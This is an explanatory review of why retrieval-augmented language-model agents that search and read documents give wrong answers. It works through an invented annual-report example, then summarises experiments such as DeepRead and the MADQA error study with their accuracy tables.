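# How language-model agents that search and read documents reach wrong answers

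## How an agent answers questions by searching and reading

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which excludes a company's internal files and this morning's news. When it lacks a fact, it may make one up. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In the basic form, the search runs only once, and the model must answer from the results even if the query was bad.

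A search-and-read agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses between searching a collection, reading part of a document, and giving its final answer, so it can try another search before it answers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish agents from fixed pipelines by who decides the order of the steps. In an agent the model decides as it goes, while a pipeline's designer decides beforehand, even if the pipeline searches several times.

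An agent that can search repeatedly finds relevant documents a good deal better than a single search does. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at Microsoft on BRIGHT, a set of questions from the StackExchange forums with a collection of 5,650 long documents. It measured the average share of a question's relevant documents that the top-ranked result covered. A single search reached 8.4 per cent, while an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same search engine reached 49.6 per cent. This sixfold difference somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because Microsoft's engine gives up ranking quality for speed and scale, and the best competing search model reached 27.8 per cent with a single search. The agent also used 2.6 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

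### Searching, opening and parsing

Retrieval means ranking passages or documents by how well they match a query. Lexical retrieval looks for shared words. Its simplest tool, grep, finds exact strings, while BM25, a standard scoring formula, gives more weight to words that are frequent in a passage and rare in the collection. Semantic retrieval turns the query and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, then returns the passages closest to the query. It can match paraphrases, so a search for "staff turnover" can find a passage about employees leaving. Lexical retrieval will miss that passage, but Tang and colleagues consider it often safer for identifiers and proper names. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes that an agent with both kinds of tool can choose between them for each query.

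A search usually returns snippets, each with a title and a few lines of text. To see more, the agent has to open the document. In a section read, it opens a chosen section or page range and reads it in order. *DocDancer* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a keyword search that returns section and page numbers along with the snippets, so that a second tool can read those sections. *DeepRead* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise pairs passage retrieval with a tool that reads consecutive paragraphs of a section.

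Before an agent can search or read documents, someone has to run them through a parser, which turns a PDF or scan into text and tables that a model can read. For scans, this includes optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters and digits into characters. Parsing also determines where a section begins and which heading belongs to which column of a table. If the parser gets the column wrong, an agent that reads the table correctly will still report the wrong number.

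### The loop

Write *s*ₜ for the state of the agent at round *t*. The state is simply the message history: the instructions, the question, and everything that has happened since. From the state the model picks an action *a*ₜ, which is a search, a read or the final answer. If the action is a search or a read, the program around the model carries it out and obtains a result *o*ₜ. Li and colleagues write the update as

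*s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where ⊕ means "append". The next round starts from the longer history. The loop ends when the model chooses the final answer, or when *t* reaches a maximum *T*.

The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. A step budget caps the tool calls, tokens or minutes the agent can use on one question, and the maximum *T* is one form of it. The trace is the full record of the agent's queries, reads, reasoning and answer.

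The model decides when to stop, just as it decides how to word a query, and nothing in this basic loop checks whether the evidence is sufficient. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop". *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists "stop" as a tool, next to web search and page fetching.

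When the budget runs out, the harness stops the search, and harnesses differ in what happens next. Suresh and colleagues' harness allows 15 rounds and then forces the model to answer with whatever it has. In Anthropic's agent software, a run that hits an optional cap on turns can end with an error code and no final response. The same failed search would therefore produce a wrong answer in the first harness and no answer in the second.

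An evidence set is the smallest set of pages or passages that suffices to answer a question. Premature stopping means answering, or giving up, before the agent has read the evidence set. Over-searching means continuing to search when the answer already has its support, or when further search is not helping. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* that over-searching not only takes time but also exposes the model to more distracting material, because every extra result lengthens the text it must work from. Deciding when to stop is harder for multi-hop questions, whose evidence lies in two or more places that the agent must connect, because an agent that has found only the first piece can already give a plausible answer.

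### An invented example

Suppose a collection holds the annual reports of Halden, a made-up toolmaker, and someone asks whether Halden's revenue grew faster in 2023 than in 2022. During 2023 Halden sold its rental business. Its 2023 report leaves rentals out and restates 2022 to match. The income statements in the two reports show these revenues, in millions:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
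| 2022 annual report (with rentals) | 500 | 550 | |
| 2023 annual report (without rentals) | | 480 | 552 |

The answer is yes, because revenue grew 10 per cent in 2022 (from 500 to 550) and 15 per cent in 2023 (from 480 to 552). The question is multi-hop, and the evidence set is two pages, one in each report. Even if the agent always gets the 10 per cent right, it can get the 2023 figure wrong in at least five ways.

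The agent may open the wrong document, which is a retrieval failure. A subsidiary, Halden Marine, publishes its own annual report, which ranks first in a search for "Halden revenue 2023". The agent finds growth of 6 per cent there and answers no.

The agent may also open Halden's own 2023 report at the chairman's letter, which gives growth of 12 per cent at constant exchange rates, and answer "yes, 12 per cent". This is a navigation failure, because the agent found the right document but read the wrong page.

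Say it does reach the income statement, but takes the row below the one it needs, "total revenue and other income", which went from 500 to 570. Now the agent reports 14 per cent. When the page is right and the answer is wrong, the fault is a comprehension failure. (A parser that attached the label "revenue" to the wrong row would yield the same 14 per cent, with no misreading by the model at all.)

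An agent can also stop searching early. The outlook section of the 2022 report forecasts 5 per cent growth for the coming year. Because the agent now has a number for each year, it answers no without opening the 2023 report.

In the last variant, the agent reads both income statements and copies every figure correctly. It takes 2022 revenue (550) from the 2022 report and 2023 revenue (552) from the 2023 report, and reports that growth collapsed to 0.4 per cent. This error is mis-aggregation, which means combining values that do not belong together, such as figures from different years, entities, units or editions. The agent had all the evidence, including the 480 it needed.

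Real companies often report different figures for the same year in different reports. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from Apple's cash flow statements. The fiscal 2021 report shows $880 million from issuing stock in 2020. The fiscal 2022 report has no such line because Apple had moved the amount into "other", which changed the 2020 figure for "other" from -$126 million to $754 million. Both reports were correct when Apple filed them. Martin therefore labels each figure with both the year it covers and the report it comes from. An agent that tracks only the period cannot tell Halden's 550 from its 480.

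### Why the answer hides the cause

Two of the five faulty runs still reach the right verdict, because growth of 12 or 14 per cent is faster than 10 per cent. A grader who checks only the "yes" will pass them. The other three produce some version of "No, growth slowed from 10 per cent", each ending in a different number, and all three read equally well. Tang and colleagues note more generally that a score on final answers does not distinguish between failing to retrieve evidence and retrieving it but ignoring it.

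Someone has to read the trace to separate the causes, and traces are long. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of search agents, which averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens each. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or labels the cause of an error. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* cautions that researchers need to calibrate these judges against human graders. It also points out that an agent's score measures the model and the harness together, so changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

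Another way to narrow down the cause is oracle retrieval, in which experimenters give the model the correct pages so that only reading and reasoning can fail. Suresh and colleagues did this with FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings that average about 140 pages. GPT-5-mini answered 94 per cent correctly when given the right pages and 92 per cent when it had to find them. So it got nine questions wrong even with the right pages, and searching added a net three errors. Each FinanceBench question concerns a single document, though, and failed searches can account for a larger share of errors when the search is harder. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that, for five of six agents, evidence the search never found accounted for between 51.6 and 64.1 per cent of errors.

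An agent can in principle notice a gap and go back, but nothing in its history shows that it missed a page. Once Halden Marine's figures are in the history, the agent can divide them correctly and draw a conclusion that follows from the result. *SGR-Bench* (2026), which includes a manual review of 176 traces, describes runs of this type, in which the later steps look plausible but rest on the wrong part of the source. An empty search result isn't much of a warning either. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) observes that an agent using a conventional search tool cannot easily tell whether the collection lacks the information or the query was badly worded.

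Models also differ widely in how often they answer when the evidence is insufficient. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four models passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Nemotron still gave an answer 98.6 per cent of the time, and Gemma 41.8 per cent. Most of these prompts also included a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier, which probably raised the rates. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a separate experiment by Joren and colleagues, in which large models tended to answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

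Pagadala and colleagues then let two of the models search for themselves, again with an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Showing 20 results per search instead of five brought the documents containing the answer into view more often, by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.0 to 6.0, so quite possibly not at all. In another test they put a page with the answer at the very top of the first results, and the agents often left the decisive source unopened. What did help was putting the decisive passage directly into the model's input. Compared with a neutral passage, that raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. The samples are small, about 25 questions per model, all of them questions the model had previously got wrong. I'd — 

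on numbers this small — treat the sizes of both gains as rough. Even with the passage in its input, Nemotron searched until its budget ran out in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer.

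## Snippets or whole sections: the DeepRead experiments

An agent that has found the right document still has to decide how much of it to read. It can keep searching and work from the few paragraphs each search returns, or it can open a section and read it through. DeepRead, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, lets an agent do both. Their experiments compare this agent with one that can only search.

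### How DeepRead works

Before DeepRead receives any question, an OCR model turns each document into text with marked headings. DeepRead then gives every paragraph three coordinates: its document, its section, and its position within the section. For every heading, it records the subsections, the number of paragraphs directly under the heading, and their length in tokens.

These headings and records form a table of contents, which goes into the prompt with the question. The agent therefore starts with a list of the sections and their approximate lengths, but none of their text.

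DeepRead's agent has two tools for accessing the text. Retrieve takes a query, ranks all the paragraphs by similarity of meaning, and returns the best two with their coordinates. ReadSection takes a document, a section, and a first and last paragraph, and returns everything in that range in the original order. An agent would normally use Retrieve to find a promising paragraph and then ReadSection to read around it. The program doesn't enforce this order, but the agent followed it on 87 to 98 per cent of questions, depending on the question set.

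Li and colleagues explain the purpose with a made-up example. Someone asks what requirements authors must satisfy before submitting a paper to ACL, a computational linguistics conference. An agent that can only search tries "format", then "anonymity", then "template", and combines the results into an answer. If it never thinks to search for a page limit, the answer omits it. Each search worked, so nothing in the results shows that a requirement is missing. An agent with ReadSection can stop guessing search terms after the first hit, because the sentence about anonymity is in the submission guidelines, and reading that section also turns up the page limit.

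A trace from the experiments follows the same pattern. The question was which agents belong to the "Analyst Team" in a paper about automated trading. The top search result was the paragraph that introduces the team, which mentions "specialized agents" but doesn't name them. The agent then read the section from that paragraph onwards and found all four in a bulleted list.

All this depends on the parser. If the OCR model wrongly labels a line of body text as a heading, neither tool can return that line. The agent's prompt includes a warning about this and an instruction to make reasonable inferences.

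### The comparison with a search-only agent

The baseline follows Search-o1, a 2025 design in which a reasoning model searches whenever it lacks a fact. Li and colleagues left out the original's step for condensing retrieved material because they thought it gained too little for the resources it used. Both agents ran on DeepSeek V3.2 with the same table of contents, two results per search and a limit of 50 rounds, so the main difference between them is ReadSection.

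Two of the four question sets concern single documents. FinanceBench has 150 questions about company filings, and ContextBench has 94 about novels, textbooks, papers and other long documents. The other two sets require several documents per question. QASPER has 143 questions that each span two to five research papers, and SyllabusQA has 196 about university course syllabi. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average weights each set equally.

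| | FinanceBench | ContextBench | QASPER | SyllabusQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search only | 80.0 | 74.5 | 65.0 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| DeepRead | 82.7 | 91.5 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| DeepRead without Retrieve | 80.7 | 91.5 | 18.9 | 15.3 | 51.6 |
| Search only, neighbouring paragraphs added | 83.3 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| DeepRead, neighbouring paragraphs added | 84.0 | 88.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
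| Search only, seven results per search | 85.3 | 85.1 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepRead, seven results per search | 88.0 | 89.4 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 83.9 |

DeepRead leads by 10.3 points on average. Its lead is 17 points on ContextBench and 2.7 points, or four questions, on FinanceBench. The smaller lead on FinanceBench makes sense if a typical question there needs a few numbers from one table, since a search result can include the whole table.

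Even there, the agent sometimes recovered from a bad search by reading. One question asked for Amazon's revenue growth from 2016 to 2017. Retrieve returned a table with sales of $152.3 billion and $187.9 billion, and the agent calculated 23.4 per cent. But these figures were pro forma, showing what sales would have been if Amazon had already owned Whole Foods and its other 2017 acquisitions at the start of 2016. To check its answer, the agent searched for the actual income statement, but the same table came back first.

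It next used the table of contents to open the balance sheet, which did not help, and another search returned the same table. It then opened an index page and worked out that the income statement should come just before the balance sheet. The section there, unhelpfully headed "AMAZON.COM, INC", contained the right figures, $136.0 billion and $177.9 billion, which give growth of 30.8 per cent.

The agent did less well in a SyllabusQA trace, where it had to find how much exams count towards the final grade in the courses that have them. The reference answer is 40 per cent for one course and 45 per cent for another. The agent searched twice and got grading tables from the same two syllabi each time. It read sections of both, found exams in only one, and answered 45 per cent. It never opened the syllabus of the other course with exams. Li and colleagues present this trace as a success because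 reading a section turned up a rule about late work, which wasn't part of the question. It looks to me like the ACL problem again, except that here the agent missed a whole document.

 ReadSection fills in the rest of a section, but the agent still has to find every document that matters.

### Reading without search

Li and colleagues also ran DeepRead without Retrieve, so the agent had to choose sections from the table of contents alone. This made little difference on single documents, where accuracy stayed at 91.5 per cent on ContextBench and fell from 82.7 to 80.7 per cent on FinanceBench. But accuracy fell from 72.7 to 18.9 per cent on QASPER and from 70.9 to 15.3 per cent on SyllabusQA.

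They take this as evidence that each tool depends on the other when a question involves several documents. That seems right, but the size of the fall is odd, because the syllabi for one question averaged only 14,300 tokens, against 165,000 for a FinanceBench filing. The agent could have read all of them, but it used only about 4,200 tokens. Headings may partly explain the fall. In a single filing, "Legal proceedings" identifies one place, whereas several research papers can each have a "Results" section, and the heading doesn't show which one reports the experiment in question.

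### More text and more calls

A simpler variant automatically attached the paragraphs before and after each search result. This raised the search-only agent's average by 6 points and DeepRead's by 0.8, but lowered DeepRead's score on ContextBench from 91.5 to 88.3 per cent. Li and colleagues checked the new failures by hand and found that, in most of them, the added paragraphs were irrelevant to the answer and led the agent to write wrong queries or choose the wrong tool. With ReadSection, the agent adds text only where it has already found something promising, while the automatic variant adds it to bad results too. This explanation is plausible, but a drop of only three questions out of 94 is weak evidence for it.

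Both agents also made more tool calls on the questions they got wrong. DeepRead averaged 8.7 calls on questions it got right and 11.0 on those it got wrong, and the search-only agent averaged 7.7 and 10.4. Li and colleagues attribute this to "pathological search patterns" in the failed runs. Some of the difference must come from question difficulty, since hard questions take more searching and are easier to get wrong. The mix of question sets probably contributes too, because DeepRead made about 11 calls per question on the two multi-document sets, where it was less accurate, and 6 or 7 on the others.

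### How much of the gain comes from reading?

Returning only two results per search handicaps the agent that has no other way of seeing text. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with three, five and seven results. DeepRead's average lead shrank from 10.3 points with two results to 7.6, 6.2 and 3.8 points, respectively. Counted in questions, its lead fell from 58 to 22 out of 583.

With seven results, the search-only agent scores slightly higher on average than DeepRead with two, at 80.1 per cent against 79.5. It is ahead on FinanceBench, QASPER and SyllabusQA, and behind only on ContextBench. Li and colleagues conclude that returning more results is not enough to close the gap. DeepRead does stay ahead when both agents get the same number of results, but raising that number closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. A good part of DeepRead's original advantage seems to come from seeing more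 text, which a search that returns more results can also provide.

Section reading holds up best on ContextBench, which Li and colleagues made themselves. They built it because splitting documents into chunks can separate passages that belong together, and they asked 12 annotators for questions that need long stretches of context. Such questions are worth testing, but ReadSection ought to do best on them. For the two multi-document sets, the language model GLM-4.7 was instructed to write questions that each draw on at least four sections, and people then removed the faulty ones. Real users may ask such questions less often.

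DeepSeek V3.2 ran the agents and was also the main judge of their answers. Its lenient instructions let it accept an answer if the reference answer "can be inferred" from it. Li and colleagues regraded the main comparisons with two other models, and DeepRead's lead over the search-only agent grew slightly, to 11.5 and 12.3 points, so the lead at two results does not depend on having DeepSeek as the judge. Smaller differences are less reliable. Adding neighbouring paragraphs raised DeepRead's QASPER score by 3.5 points with DeepSeek as judge, but lowered it by 6.3 with GLM-4.7 and by 3.5 with Qwen3. A gap of 3.8 points between two agents with seven results is small enough that the choice of judge could matter.

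### Agents that search when they could read

DeepRead's agent used its reading tool on most questions, but other agents with the same choice mostly search. In *Locate, Judge, Read*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave a single agent every search and reading tool and eight rounds to use them. They tested it on M3DocVQA, which has 2,441 questions about 3,368 PDFs derived from Wikipedia. The agent used no reading tool on 74 per cent of the questions. Lin and Wei think this is because a search immediately returns new material, while a read uses up a round without producing new hits. In an earlier version, they told the agent to spend its first rounds locating evidence and the rest reading, but this had almost no effect.

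They then gave the reading to a second agent. At first this reader could still search, and it went back to searching on 66 of 76 calls, so they took the search tool away. In the final system, one agent can only search and the other can only read. Between them, a fixed step checks whether the evidence covers every link in the question, and the program runs a follow-up search if it doesn't.

The divided system scored 47.5 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, against 45.6 for the single agent. The difference is small but probably real (95 per cent interval 0.5 to 3.4 points). The single agent had the same checking step and found all the necessary documents slightly more often (86.0 against 84.6 per cent), so retrieval does not explain its lower score. Even in the divided system, the reader opened nothing on 58 per cent of questions.

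Lin and Wei use "reading" more narrowly than DeepRead does, to mean opening an image or a table, or expanding the text around a search hit. In their example, the system has to find which of the drivers who finished one lap down in a 1979 race at Trenton has won the Indianapolis 500 most often. The race page names the winners in its prose, but the drivers one lap down appear only in a results table stored as an image. A version without a reader searched the race page four times, retrieved the list of Indianapolis 500 winners, and answered "Al Unser", a name from the race page's prose. The full system opened the table, found four drivers one lap down, and correctly answered "Rick Mears".

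The single agent also got this question right, by opening the table straight after its first search. The example therefore shows why an agent has to read the table, but gives little evidence about whether that should be a separate agent. How much reading helps also depends on the documents. Removing the reader lowered the score by 9.8 points on a set of long PDFs full of charts and tables, but made no difference on a set of short news articles, which the search had already returned whole.

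*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) found a similar imbalance with stronger models. Its search tool stores a ranking of up to 1,000 documents but shows only the first five excerpts. A second tool lets the agent browse further down the ranking, and a third opens a document. The prompt tells the agent to browse the current ranking before repeatedly rewriting the query, and to open promising candidates. GPT-5.5 still averaged 13.5 searches, 5.0 reads and less than one use of the browsing tool per question.

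The test used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a collection of about 100,000 web documents. GPT-5.5's searches retrieved 94.7 per cent of the evidence documents, the agent saw excerpts from 73.6 per cent, and it opened or cited 58.9 per cent. The first figure overstates how well the search worked, because a document ranked 900th counts as retrieved. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, storing 1,000 documents instead of five raised the share retrieved from 70.5 to 95.8 per cent, but the share the agent saw never went above 74.7 per cent.

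Rewording a query also brings in fewer new documents each time. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 traces from an agent that received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. This supports the advice to look at existing candidates before writing another query, although a search that returns four new documents can still be worth making.

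Training can lead an agent to search less and read more. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DocAtlas*, gave a small model separate tools for searching, reading, taking notes and reviewing them, and trained it by rewarding only correct final answers. Searches fell by 28 per cent and reads rose by 28 per cent, while accuracy on long PDFs rose from 61.0 to 63.7 per cent. Use of the note tools rose even more, so the gain can't be attributed to reading alone. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, they removed the reading tool and fed the search results directly to the model. Accuracy fell from 71.4 to 67.2 per cent.

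### Choosing what to open

But a section is not always the right amount to read. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents that open whole web pages with agents that open one named section. They tried three ranking methods on three question sets. Opening sections cut the number of tokens by a third to a half in all nine pairings, but lowered accuracy in six of them. The three exceptions all combined lexical and semantic ranking.

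The agent has to pick the right section, and headings often don't give it enough information to do so. Wang and colleagues' system, Sieve, shows the headings of each result along with a snippet of up to 25 words chosen to match the query. Removing the snippet lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points. With snippets, and with filters that let the agent require or exclude words, Sieve beat the best whole-page agent on each set by 0.7 to 3.1 points while using 21 to 51 per cent fewer tokens. On their version of BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that automatically received the full text of every result answered 13.6 per cent of questions correctly, while one that used the same lexical ranking but chose which pages to open answered 34.7 per cent correctly.

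*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards short extracts. Its search retrieves passages of up to 1,024 tokens but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. To read more, the agent names a document and describes what it is looking for, and the program returns the best-matching passage and the one before it. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that received whole passages answered 62.6 per cent of questions correctly. Better ranking and showing only snippets raised this to 70.8 per cent. Adding the option to read more, along with a filter for repeated snippets, raised it to 80.1 per cent.

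With GPT-5.4 as the agent, CORE reached 94.9 per cent, ahead of two systems whose agents open or summarise full documents (91.5 and 84.7). This limits the case for reading whole sections more than the case for reading beyond a snippet, because CORE's agent also finds a place first and then asks for the text around it. It gets two passages, whereas DeepRead's agent could take the entire section. Two passages may well be enough for a question with one short answer, as in BrowseComp-Plus. A question that asks for every requirement in a set of guidelines is a harder test of CORE's design.

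Better searching can also help a lot. In *Question's Gambit*, Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) changed only the first step of Hsu and colleagues' agent. A program splits the question into separate clues, searches for each, and gives the agent the best documents from the combined results. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 83.1 to 90.5 per cent. But the method starts from clues in the question, and a question about what ACL requires of authors contains no clue about a page limit.

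## Where 3,273 wrong answers went wrong: the MADQA study

In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) studied at which step agents go wrong. They sorted 3,273 wrong answers from 17 agents by how close each agent had come to the right page. They also had people answer the same questions with the same search engine.

### The questions and the agents

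The question set is called MADQA, short for Multimodal Agentic Document QA. It is "multimodal" because many answers depend on tables, checkboxes or handwriting as well as plain text. Annotators wrote 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs and marked the evidence set for each question. The PDFs total 18,619 pages and range from one-page posters to an 859-page expense file. About one question in six is multi-hop.

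One multi-hop question asks for the total excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. One report gives the figures for 2014 to 2018 and the next gives 2019, so the agent has to find both and add up the figures. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, 2026) gives the answer as $321 million. The search is also harder because a heading on one of the pages uses "building permit surpluses" instead of "excess revenue".

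The test set has 500 questions. Most were chosen because they separate strong models from weak ones, but Borchmann and colleagues reserved 100 places for very hard questions, which they describe as unsolved by any current model. That description can't be quite right, because two of their agents scored above 80 per cent, more than they could have got from the other 400 questions alone. The selection rule also admitted questions that one of 16 trial models had solved.

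All 17 agents had one tool, a BM25 keyword search over the text of individual pages, which returned images of the five best-matching pages. An agent could search up to nine times before it had to answer in a few words and cite the pages it relied on. It couldn't open a document or turn to the next page, so to see page 12 after page 11, it had to write a query that page 12 would match.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, an LLM, graded the answers. In a check of 200 answers, it rejected 2 per cent of those that people accepted and accepted none that people rejected.

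### Sorting errors by cited pages

A program sorted the wrong answers by comparing the pages each agent cited with the evidence set. Write *C* for the cited pages and *E* for the evidence set. Precision *P* is the share of cited pages that belong to the evidence set, recall *R* is the share of the evidence set that the agent cited, and page F1 combines the two:

*P* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*C*|  *R* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|  F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

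Page F1 is zero if the agent cited no page from the evidence set. Document F1 is calculated the same way, using documents instead of pages. How an error is classified depends on whether each score is zero, not on its exact value.

| Type of error | Rule | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval failure (wrong document) | document F1 = 0 | 1,167 | 35.7% |
| Navigation failure (right document, wrong page) | document F1 > 0, page F1 = 0 | 753 | 23.0% |
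| Comprehension failure (right page, wrong answer) | page F1 > 0 | 941 | 28.8% |
| Refusal | no answer | 412 | 12.6% |

The labels take little work to assign, and anyone with the citations would get the same ones, because nobody has to judge the cause of an error. But they depend on what an agent cited, which can differ from what it read. If an agent saw the right page, misread it, and then cited some other document, the program would label the error a retrieval failure. The search logs record which pages each agent received, but Borchmann and colleagues use them to study queries, not to assign these labels.

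The rule for comprehension failures is also broad, because citing one correct page is enough to meet it. Suppose an agent finds only the 2019 Minnesota report, cites the right page of it, and gives that year's figure as the total. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its page F1 is 2/3. The program records a comprehension failure, although the agent read the page correctly and never found the other report.

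Similarly, one of the people in the study, asked whether a sodium level was within the normal range, found the test result but not the separate page with the normal range. In their manual analysis, Borchmann and colleagues call this "incomplete evidence retrieval", but the program's rule would classify it as a comprehension failure if the person cited the test result. Some of the 941 comprehension failures must be incomplete searches like this one, but the published figures don't show how many.

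### Strong and weak agents

The totals combine agents that fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the wrong document on 4.0 per cent of the questions, compared with 21.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had the right page and the wrong answer on 8.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 Nano gave no answer to 48.2 per cent of the questions, although it had been told that the answer was definitely in the documents. Borchmann and colleagues interpret this as giving up the search too early. GPT-4.1 Nano accounts for 241 of the 412 refusals in the table, and without it refusals would make up about 6 per cent of errors.

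Borchmann and colleagues give two accounts of what holds back the strongest agents. They write in the caption to their main results that retrieval, not reasoning, "remains the primary bottleneck", but in the caption to their error chart that retrieval is largely solved for top systems and the bottleneck is now extracting the answer. The appendix text supports the second account, though in another caption there they name both kinds of failure.

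The appendix gives error figures for some agents but has no table covering all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about twice as many comprehension failures as retrieval failures. The only figures for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate agent, cover the 54 questions that it got wrong and people got right. Retrieval and comprehension failures each account for 43 per cent of those. So comprehension is the largest category, or tied for largest, for the two best agents, and the caption to the error chart is correct on that point.

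These agents may still not have solved retrieval. About 19 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were wrong, and navigation failures and refusals together made up 6 or 7 percentage points of that. When an agent can reach a page only by searching for it, ending up on the wrong page is also a search failure. If most of those 6 or 7 points were navigation failures, Claude missed the right page slightly more often than it found the page and answered wrongly. The difference would be larger if comprehension failures in which Claude had only part of the evidence were also counted as search failures.

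The claim that retrieval is the bottleneck rests mainly on a test with people. They scored 99.4 per cent when they were given the right pages and 82.2 per cent when they had to search. There is no such result for the agents, so we don't know how much they would gain from being given the right pages.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* defines retrieval failures differently from MADQA. An LLM judge decides whether the agent ever gathered enough evidence to answer, and any error without enough evidence counts as a retrieval gap. In a sample of 200 questions on the open web, these gaps made up 68 to 88 per cent of the errors of four agents. That share reflects the definition as well as the greater difficulty of searching the web than 800 PDFs. The agent that found only one of the two Minnesota reports would have a retrieval gap under this definition,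 but a comprehension failure under MADQA's.

### Rewording a failed query

Borchmann and colleagues also measured how much each agent changed its query from one search to the next. They turned the queries into vectors and took the cosine distance between consecutive ones, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. For a run with *k* queries *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, the average change is

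*d* = [1 / (*k* − 1)] × Σ (1 − cos(*q*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ₊₁)), summed over *i* = 1 to *k* − 1

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its queries the most, with a value of 0.38, while GPT-4.1 Nano, at 0.10, barely changed them. In general, the agents that changed their queries more were more accurate. They were also more likely to find the right document after the first search missed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in more than 90 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 per cent and GPT-4.1 Nano in 12 per cent.

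The study doesn't establish that changing queries more causes better answers, because it compares different models, and GPT-4.1 Nano is weaker than Claude at nearly everything. It didn't test whether a weak agent does better when told to change its queries more. The distance measure also fits keyword search poorly. Replacing "excess" with "surplus" hardly changes a query's meaning, so the distance is small, but it can completely change the search results.

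All the systems did worse on questions that took more than one query. GPT-4.1 Nano's score fell from 46.1 to 13.2 per cent, and people's from 86.4 to 79.5. Part of the drop must be due to difficulty, since easy questions are more likely to need only one search.

### When the evidence is on dissimilar pages

Borchmann and colleagues tested whether the distance between pieces of evidence affects accuracy on multi-hop questions. They averaged the accuracy of five models on 372 of these questions from the full set, half with evidence on several pages of one document and half with evidence in several documents. They measured distance in pages and also in meaning, as the cosine distance between the vectors of the evidence pages.

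Within a single document, the number of pages between the pieces of evidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.06). The difference in meaning between the pages had a stronger correlation (−0.26). The models answered 72.4 per cent of the questions correctly when the pages were most alike in meaning and 34.8 per cent when they were least alike.

| Distance in meaning | Questions, one document | Accuracy | Questions, several documents | Accuracy |
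| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.15 | 29 | 72.4% | 18 | 80.0% |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 38 | 71.1% | 17 | 80.0% |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 51 | 56.9% | 26 | 77.7% |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 45 | 64.0% | 43 | 77.2% |
| above 0.6 | 23 | 34.8% | 82 | 72.4% |

The study's main text presents the 38-point drop as a result about multi-hop questions in general, but it applies only to the first half of the table. When the evidence was in several documents, accuracy fell by less than 8 points. The lowest figure comes from just 23 questions, and accuracy rises between the third and fourth rows. A correlation of −0.26 means that distance accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

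The effect within documents is still plausible. A search for the first piece of evidence tends to bring up pages that resemble it, so a page about something else needs its own query. When a question spans several documents, it often names the things to compare, which makes it clear from the start that at least two searches are needed. Borchmann and colleagues suggest that this is why questions across documents were easier overall, at 75.7 per cent against 61.2.

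### People with the same search engine

People answered all 500 test questions with the same keyword search and scored the same as the best agent. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column measures how accuracy varies with effort, which the next subsection covers.

| | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents | Kuiper statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
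| People | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 73.2 |
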